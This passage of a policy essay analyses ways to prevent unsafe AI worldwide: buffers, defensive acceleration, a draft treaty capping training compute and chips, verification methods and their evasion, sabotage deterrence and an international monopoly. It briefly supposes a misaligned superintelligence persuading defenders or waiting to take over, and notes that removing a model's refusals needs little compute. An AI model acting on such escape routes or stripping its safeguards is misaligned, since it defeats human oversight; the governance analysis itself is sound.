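The idea has some support among officials and developers. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that whoever gets there first has a "significant but perishable" advantage. Dean Ball writes in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that after Mythos, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks seemed to favour staggered releases for models like it. Even an open-weight developer can create a short buffer. Axios reports that Z.ai did this by first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

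How much a buffer helps depends on how long the defence takes. With a four-month buffer, a company that installs patches within a week is safe. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old equipment barely benefits, because it is still vulnerable for twenty months instead of twenty-four. Slow defenders have to start before anybody knows exactly what the threat will be.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

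Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, too hard to solve. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on OpenAI's site that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, with help from their unreleased models.

The companies told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding their methods, have restricted access to the findings, and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Defenders can move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

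This is almost exactly what Toner recommended. The companies limit the dangerous knowledge to a few people for a while, and everyone else is supposed to use that time to make it harmless. If the companies had published the methods immediately, attackers could have started before most organisations had changed anything, but few organisations would have hurried if the companies had said nothing.

It is also an unusually favourable case, because the replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years developing the new standards because they feared quantum computers, and the US standards agency had published the first of them in 2024. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that good defences help wherever a threat comes from. No comparable finished defence existed when Covid-19 appeared.

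Nobody outside the companies knows how long this buffer will last. Suppose closed models sold to the public can find the same weaknesses by spring 2027, and open-weight models follow three to seven months later. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have finished moving by the time criminals could download such a model, but a bank that kept to its old timetable would not have. A foreign laboratory could get there sooner, and it now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. According to the statement, American labs aren't the only ones doing this research.

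Moving to new standards also can't protect encrypted messages that someone recorded years ago. If that person learns how to break the old system, they can still read the messages. This hardly matters for a bank transfer, but it could matter a lot for an informant's name.

### Defensive acceleration

Buffers are meant to gain time without changing the balance between attackers and defenders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change that balance. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help people attack. Examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people check what they read.

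Buterin prefers defences that don't put a central authority in charge. An air filter protects a classroom from a virus whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a bat, and it requires no surveillance or restrictions on who may own a computer. This makes d/acc attractive to people who fear governments as much as they fear AI.

Its main difficulty is funding, because many defences are public goods, which people tend to use without paying for. Buterin has long supported new ways of funding such goods, but they still provide little money compared with what companies spend on AI. It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive, as with AI that finds software flaws, which attackers can also use.

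Defences also have to arrive in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin took seriously the possibility that superintelligence could come within a few years and that defensive technology alone wouldn't be enough. He first suggested adding legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. So even a leading advocate of decentralised defence would keep an emergency power that somebody would have to control.

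### Harms with no recovery

Society became resilient to computer worms mostly by being hurt and then improving. Each worm did limited damage, the victims recovered, and the next version of the software was better. This process works for harms that are bounded and repeated. The claim that nearly all advanced AI systems must be safe is about harms that nobody recovers from, which leave no chance to improve afterward.

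*AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, does not really settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are describing what they see as the median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on others. They also reject a fast takeoff. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there is a 5 per cent chance of something much worse, which would be reason enough to want more protection. They answer that drastic measures would do harm if AI turns out to be normal. Both points are reasonable, so whether to take such measures depends largely on how likely the bad outcome is and how much harm the measures would do.

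The best argument for resilience is that an attacker can rarely cause a catastrophe in one step. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Health authorities can still detect and contain an outbreak after an attack. Few routes to irrecoverable harm avoid all these obstacles.

Suppose an attack has to get past five independent defences, and each stops 80 per cent of the attacks that reach it. About one attack in 3,000 would succeed, so the chance that a hundred serious attempts all failed would be about 97 per cent. If each defence stopped 90 per cent instead, one attack in 100,000 would succeed, and the chance that all hundred failed would rise to 99.9 per cent. Modest improvements to several defences can therefore do as much as making one nearly perfect.

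But the defences may not be independent. A scientist with a legitimate laboratory already has the materials, equipment and skill, and so can get past three of the five defences. If the other two each stop 90 per cent of attempts, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the chance of stopping a hundred attempts in a row is only 37 per cent. Few scientists want to kill millions of people, so assuming a hundred such attempts is very pessimistic. But the example shows why governments should pay most attention to defences that still work against an insider, such as clean air and early detection of outbreaks.

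The reply is less convincing for a misaligned superintelligence. People can list the steps in making a virus and put an obstacle at each one, but they can't list the steps that something much cleverer than they are would take. It might persuade the people who run the defences, or wait until they had handed their work over to it. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this idea of superintelligence incoherent. If they are wrong, resilience still helps a little, because isolated computers and independent institutions would slow such a system down, but relying on resilience alone would be reckless.

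Resilience therefore seems good enough for most of the harm AI can help people do today, provided that governments and companies pay for it. It could also let a control regime cover far fewer capabilities, only those for which a single successful attack might be catastrophic and no defence is ready. However, an AI that can design a pandemic virus can probably also design vaccines, so forbidding even a few capabilities would affect many people who mean no harm.

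## What would it take to prevent unsafe systems everywhere?

Governments might try to stop anyone from building an AI with the most dangerous capabilities. A law that banned those capabilities directly would be hard to write, because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The most detailed proposal, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, therefore limits what goes into a model, mainly computing power and research.

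The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, so the treaty sets low limits on training. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in nearly every other country. Anyone who tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

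### Limits on training and chips

The rules depend on how much computing a training run uses:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run. They can review the code and data, and they allow only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.
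- Developers may give a model that already exists at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. The limits would let people keep using those models but would stop developers from training larger successors.

The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent capacity in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

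The limit on chips helps to enforce the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips rarely reach full speed during training, so suppose that 16 of them average half of it. Together they perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second

At that rate, they take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. With 8-bit numbers the chips run twice as fast, which cuts these times to about one week and two years. Scher and colleagues use these faster figures, as does the table below. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could easily evade the approval rule, but would need years to finish a banned training run.

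| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When governments should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

The limit on further training is harder to enforce. Sixteen chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in two and a half to five months, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could secretly train an open-weight model further than the treaty allows. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute. The treaty would therefore do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models people have already downloaded.

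Owners could also pool their chips. A hundred clusters of 16 chips could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a week or two if they worked as efficiently as a single large cluster. At present they can't work that efficiently, because training a large model requires very fast connections between chips. The treaty would ban research on ways to avoid this requirement.

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easier part to track. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes nearly all of those chips, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. If inspectors couldn't track a known factory's output, the treaty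 would require the factory to stop making AI chips.

Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but around a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

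Records of who bought a chip may not reveal where it is. Satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, which use about 10 megawatts and need unusually large cooling equipment for buildings of their size. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, since millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 chips.

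A hidden site with 10,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit, in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a government were actively hiding its chips, nobody could rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. These conclusions come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect hidden sites better.

To find smaller sites, the treaty would depend mostly on informants. A secret data centre needs builders, suppliers, technicians and researchers, and any of them might report it. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

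After a tip-off, a country could request a "challenge inspection" of the suspected site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. But the treaty's council would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto inspections on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this procedure, gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has ever requested one. A veto would look suspicious, but inspectors still wouldn't learn what was in the building.

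The timetable also looks optimistic. The draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but according to one of its appendices, the smallest ones will probably take until the second year. Most AI chips are in a few large sites, so inspectors could be watching most of the world's AI computing power within days, but many small clusters would remain illegal and undetected for much longer.

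### Checking what the chips do

Owners could keep using monitored chips to run existing models, but not to train large new ones. At first, inspectors would check this in person, using cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the owner's declared work to see whether the results matched. Because training needs faster connections between chips than running a model does, inspectors could install slower cables that make large-scale training impractical. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to shut the chips down.

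Switching chips off already works, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole site at once. But a shutdown would also stop ordinary uses of AI, and governments would be less likely to sign a treaty that often required one. This is the main reason to develop mechanisms that can check what a chip computes without an inspector on site.

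The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes several such mechanisms in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A chip could work only with other approved chips, which would limit cluster size. It could need a new licence after a certain amount of computation, so a regulator could stop it by withholding the licence. It could also prove roughly where it is. If a station sends the chip a message and gets a signed reply within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the station, since no signal travels faster than light.

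Phones already contain secure hardware that can do some similar things, such as disabling a stolen phone. Chipmakers could add location checks to existing AI chips through software updates. But Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline the updates, and that current security probably wouldn't withstand a determined government.

A more ambitious proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*. Each AI chip would come with a second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, which could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) judge that existing commercial security could provide a temporary version but would probably not be good enough for rival governments. China and the United States would each worry that the other's design contained a backdoor.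 They could design the processor together, or fit each chip with one processor from each country and shut the chip down if the processors disagreed.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, if a saboteur slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. That risk of detection might deter a company, but a government might accept it, so factories would need other safeguards.

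Sales records, satellites, inspectors, cameras and whistleblower schemes already exist, although nobody has combined them into a system for monitoring AI worldwide. Secure processors that rival governments would trust still have to be developed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms good enough to resist covert attacks by governments. Manufacturers would then have to build new chips or modify old ones.

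### Needing less compute each year

Even perfect monitoring of large clusters would become less useful over time, because training keeps getting more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the treaty would no longer prohibit it.

A common estimate is threefold a year, but the true rate is very uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.

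Other estimates are more extreme. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets only 1.6 when the training data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets about 60 by looking at how quickly developers match a capability that someone else has already reached. A reply to the LessWrong version of that post puts the figure between three and 60.

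| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP can do what 10^26 does today |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 9.8 |
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A developer catching up can use better data and distillation, so Gundlach's figure is probably too low for the treaty's purposes. The catch-up rate is more relevant to whether someone could secretly reproduce today's best models than to how soon they could surpass them, because they would then have no better model to copy.

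The chip limit has the same problem. Suppose 16 H100s is the right limit today, and progress cuts the number of chips needed for the same capabilities to a third each year. To keep those capabilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

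Hardware also improves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, this would make a given capability 4.5 times cheaper each year, and a hundred times cheaper in about three years.

However, a limit on compute might slow this progress. Some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two such changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that these gains would have looked much smaller if training runs hadn't grown.

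This is a good reason to doubt that threefold progress would continue under a strict limit. But even Gundlach's rate of 1.6 times a year would weaken the limit a hundredfold in ten years, and Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades. Epoch AI adds that much of the progress may come from better data, which developers might keep improving without larger training runs.

### Why the treaty restricts research

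Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must also slow research into better AI methods. They dislike this idea and write that restricting research is normally a mistake. Their proposed treaty would ban or monitor work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on designing and making better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

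They also worry that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance could drop suddenly. One study they cite estimates that the transformer alone cut it about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Governments would have time to lower their limits if the decline were a gradual threefold a year, but they might not after a sudden drop. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits would hardly matter.

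Research is even harder to detect than training. Scher reports Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the number the treaty would let anyone own without monitoring. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still waste a lot of effort on methods it couldn't test properly.

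Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance. Governments could use interviews, informants and ordinary intelligence work almost immediately. Other methods need more development, such as having an AI search a company's code for forbidden research without revealing trade secrets to the inspectors. One of the more promising checks is to have inspectors review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. This could expose secret research because a discovery made on a few hidden chips usually takes many more chips to exploit. The check doesn't help if the offender also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

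Most researchers would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that criminalising this work would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take at least 40 years instead of four. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because a small group can often make the most important discoveries.

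A bigger difficulty is that AI can now do some of the research, as it does at Anthropic. The treaty lets people keep running existing models, and its checks on research are mainly aimed at humans. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that if AI could already automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it. They said this would be more intrusive.

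Governments could do this fairly well at monitored data centres, by scanning what users ask and what the models write, but not on private hardware. The best open-weight models need dozens of chips, so running one well would usually require a monitored site. But somewhat weaker models fit on a single server, which typically holds eight chips, and the treaty would allow two such servers without monitoring. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. It is probably no longer sufficient without much more control over how people use existing models.

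### Starting gradually

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. In a staged version, the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. They would then open direct lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. Later they would test inspection methods together, negotiate limits and bring in other countries before adopting the full treaty.

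Arms control has often developed this way, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones failed. But delay would make a compute limit less effective. If the first stages took four years and progress remained threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would then allow roughly what 10^26 allows today. To get the protection originally planned, governments would have to lower the limit to about 10^22, the level at which monitoring was supposed to begin, and they would have many more chips to find.

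### What the treaty gives up

Under the treaty, the world would give up most of the benefits of better general-purpose AI for as long as the treaty lasted. If it had taken effect in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues published it, developers would probably not have trained the Claude models that later proved security properties of open-source software. Medical researchers could keep using older models and build specialised ones, but they would lack general systems that might speed up many kinds of research at once. If alignment turned out to be easy, much of this loss would have been unnecessary.

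### Caps, licences and liability

Aguirre's plan would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. It would also limit any AI to 10^20 operations a second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. No model had reached the training cap in early 2025, but the compute used for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so some may have passed it since.

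The caps are a backstop against superintelligence. For AI below the caps, Aguirre relies on licensing and legal liability. The rules would be strictest for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Their developers would need approval before training and would have to show before release that the risk of major harm was acceptably low. They would also be liable for any harm their systems did, even if they had been careful, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Weak, narrow or passive systems would face lighter rules, which would encourage companies to build tools instead of independent agents.

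He would count the compute used to train a larger model toward the total for any model distilled from it, so developers couldn't get around the cap by copying a huge model into a small one.

Extra monitoring would begin at clusters of about 1,000 H100s, so most computer owners would notice nothing. A cluster just below that size, using 16-bit numbers at half its peak speed, would take 64 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. But Aguirre doesn't propose a general ban on AI research, so methods could keep improving. After four years of threefold annual progress, the same cluster could match what 10^27 FLOP achieves today in less than ten months. Aguirre sees the plan as a way to gain time. He accepts that better methods and cheaper hardware will erode the caps, and would let an international agency lower them.

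The plan's cap might also permit a dangerous AGI, because nobody knows that 10^27 FLOP is too little compute to build one. Aguirre doubts that a compute limit would prevent one unless it were quite low, so the plan relies heavily on licences and liability. Liability deters companies that have money to lose and believe they might have to pay. It has little effect on terrorists, secret government projects or developers who are sure that their system is safe, and nobody could collect damages if a system caused human extinction.

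People would lose less under this plan than under the treaty, because companies could keep improving tools for science and medicine. Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would take longer without AGI and considers this a real loss.

### Development under common standards

Aarne and Petrie's hardware could support a still more permissive agreement. Governments would agree on safety rules for training and testing AI, and the processors attached to the chips would either prove that developers had followed the rules or block work that broke them. Developers could keep building more powerful systems as long as they complied, and governments could update the rules as they learned more. This agreement would give up the fewest benefits, though testing would delay some models.

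It would also leave the most important technical problem unsolved. A chip can check that a developer ran a required test, but a dangerous AI might still pass it. Someone could steal a powerful model by compromising a single device, then run it on chips without these processors. Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power.

Common standards would be the best of these designs if researchers could write tests that a dangerous AI would reliably fail. Until they can, a limit on training offers more protection because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous model. The special processors would take years to develop and install, so governments that wanted to act in 2027 would have to rely on training limits, chip records and inspectors, whichever design they preferred in the long run.

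## Who could impose the rules on everyone?

No government has authority over all the others, so a rule meant to bind every AI developer needs either the consent of every country or somebody strong enough to impose it. Developers can't be left to police themselves. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that governance below the level of the state is too weak when people gain more from a harmful act than they lose through others' disapproval. Countries can also gain more from a harmful act than they lose through disapproval, and there is no world police force to stop them.

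### The holdout problem

A rule that works only if everyone accepts it gives each country a reason to hold out. Suppose 100 countries each value a worldwide ban on superintelligence at $10 billion, and the ban is worthless unless all join. Once 99 have signed, the last one can demand up to $990 billion, which is what the others would lose if it refused. Every country would like to be the last to sign, so the negotiations may never finish. In practice the last country would probably settle for much less, since it also wants the ban and the others can threaten it with sanctions.

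Countries that have signed may also cheat. The more fully the others comply, the further ahead a secret project can get. In *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, Lee Kwang-hyung describes the U.S. and China as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both slowed down, but each fears that if it slows down, the other will speed up.

Whether this is really a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous governments think racing is. Suppose these numbers show how good each outcome is for one country if nobody loses control of an AI:

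| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Without a risk of catastrophe, racing is better whatever the rival does. Now suppose each country that races has an independent probability *d* of causing a catastrophe, which scores −100 for everyone. If the rival pauses, racing scores 4(1 − d) − 100d on average. That is better than the 3 from pausing only if *d* is below about 1 per cent, and the limit is almost the same if the rival races. A government that believed the risk was 10 per cent would have no reason to cheat.

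However, some governments may think that living under a rival's superintelligence would be almost as bad as extinction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

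In the model, if being left behind scores −90 instead of 1, and *d* is 50 per cent, a country with a racing rival scores about −75 by racing and −95 by pausing. It should therefore race, although a catastrophe is then 75 per cent likely. But if the rival pauses, the country should still pause. Each country does best by matching the other, so both could pause if each were sure the other had paused.

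Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* is more pessimistic. It argues that Washington is unlikely to accept a freeze if it can't confirm that Beijing is honouring it, and that Beijing is unlikely to pause while American firms are ahead. Inspection can at least partly solve Washington's problem, but it doesn't help with Beijing's, which is about who gains from the terms.

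### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues don't expect every country to agree freely to the treaty that the United States and China would lead. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and only members could own AI chips that might be dangerous if unsupervised. Countries that stayed out would face export controls and, if they tried to build superintelligence, sanctions and visa bans.

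If these measures failed, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing its chips, or bombing its data centre. The response would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to state publicly what would end the attack. The attacker could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

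A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Even after leaving, it would still be open to attack if it worked on superintelligence.

The draft is this strict because four countries got nuclear weapons outside the treaty it imitates. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea withdrew and tested one in 2006. Most people consider the treaty a success, since far more countries could have built bombs. But Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence built outside their treaty about as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war, so a ban on superintelligence would fail if it had even one such exception.

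Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, is more encouraged by the nuclear example. In Persuasion, Miotti calls for a similar prohibition treaty and points out that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But this shows that countries with bombs have chosen not to use them, a choice the owner of a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't have.

The coalition's main weakness is that nobody could enforce the treaty against its two leaders. Each could block the treaty's council from calling for sanctions against it, just as it could block inspections. The only remaining penalty would be an attack by the other, and both have nuclear weapons. As a less dangerous option, Scher and colleagues suggest that both countries install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Each would then have to trust the other not to use the switch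 in a trade dispute.

Smaller countries might also resent the arrangement, because the council could amend the treaty without their consent, while they could only make recommendations. The council could become fairer by admitting more members, such as France or India, but each new member would get a veto, so decisions would be easier to block.

One government can already exert a lot of control over companies on its own territory. According to Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company had to disable both. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that government action took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. These reports are good evidence that Washington can stop an American company from running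 a closed model. But it could not have done the same to a Chinese open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It would have needed help from China and probably from many other governments.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems ready for such a coalition. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. One reason to be suspicious of such requests, Lee notes, is that rules written before latecomers catch up tend to favour the companies already in front.

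Still, Lee thinks China may have its own reason to cooperate. Its leaders care about social stability as much as about catching up with the United States, and an AI that hacked state institutions or spread disinformation would threaten that stability. That concern is a firmer basis for a treaty than goodwill, though it would lead China to control AI at home before accepting foreign inspectors.

### Mutual threats of sabotage

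Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without the threat of force would fail, because armed forces want many of the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. They propose relying on the threat itself through *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which each great power knows that if it tries to dominate the others with AI, they will sabotage the project. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

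The argument is that a country building a superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it could either lose control of the system or keep control and use it to dominate them. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it finishes. They can start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training process, then openly attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre.

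Protecting a project from all of this would be very difficult. A huge underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, whether or not those powers recognise it.

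The threat of sabotage is an attractive answer to the holdout problem because it doesn't require consent. A country that refuses to sign anything can still have its data centre sabotaged. But the threat works only against projects that others can find and hit. To stop terrorists and other small groups, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on keeping chips and model weights out of their hands.

The standoff could easily be unstable. It is much harder to tell whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or a customer-service system than to detect a missile launch. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

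Suppose ten large projects look suspicious each year, and rivals have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack each one. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 18 per cent in a year and 87 per cent over ten years. Most of these attacks might be quiet hacking that did not lead to war, but some might be more serious.

A deeper difference from the nuclear standoff is that MAIM rewards attacking early, when the evidence is weakest. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait, because it can retaliate even after an attack. Under MAIM, a country that waits may find that its rival's superintelligence already exists and can defend itself.

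Sabotage may only delay a determined country. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium enrichment machines. About fifteen years later, in June 2025, both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A delay that long would be extremely valuable with AI, but AI projects recover faster than enrichment plants if their researchers and code survive.

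To maintain the standoff, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to state clearly what they would treat as a provocation, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They also suggest a joint off-switch and don't expect the standoff to last for decades. With these additions, MAIM begins to resemble the treaty it was supposed to replace. The threat of sabotage probably does make a crash programme riskier, but it would be safer to keep sabotage as a last resort within a broader agreement than to rely on it alone.

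### An international monopoly

A different approach is to give dangerous AI development to a single international body and forbid it everywhere else. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in June 1946. Under the plan, presented by Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. Countries would not be able to use their Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. Once the controls worked, the United States would destroy its bombs.

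The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and the controls set up afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, since it expected to be outvoted, and it did not want foreigners inspecting its territory. It was already working on its own bomb. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect against Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

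Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly should be reconsidered for AI. It would require less invasive monitoring, because any large project outside the monopoly would be a violation and inspectors would not have to judge whether a national project was safe. They admit that countries might lose some sovereignty, and they think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly would be more feasible than nonproliferation or a system of verified limits.

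In 1946 only one country had the bomb, and the plan asked the others to stop developing one while that country still had its own. In 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model is only months behind the best American ones, so a freeze would lock in a smaller inequality, which could make an agreement easier. But private companies own most of the leading AI projects, and their shareholders would expect compensation for giving them up. The order of the steps could also cause the same quarrel as in 1946, because the side that is ahead will want inspectors in place before it hands over its models, while the other side will want the models first.

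In 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a weaker international body for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own them. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea. Within a year, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the search for a single institution had faded because AI's problems and the organisations involved were too varied. That is a fair objection to one agency for everything from biased hiring software to superintelligence, but a less convincing one to an agency that deals only with the few largest training projects.

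A monopoly also makes everyone's safety depend on one project. It removes the pressure to race, but if the project makes a mistake with a superintelligence, nobody else's caution will help.

### One developer stops all the others

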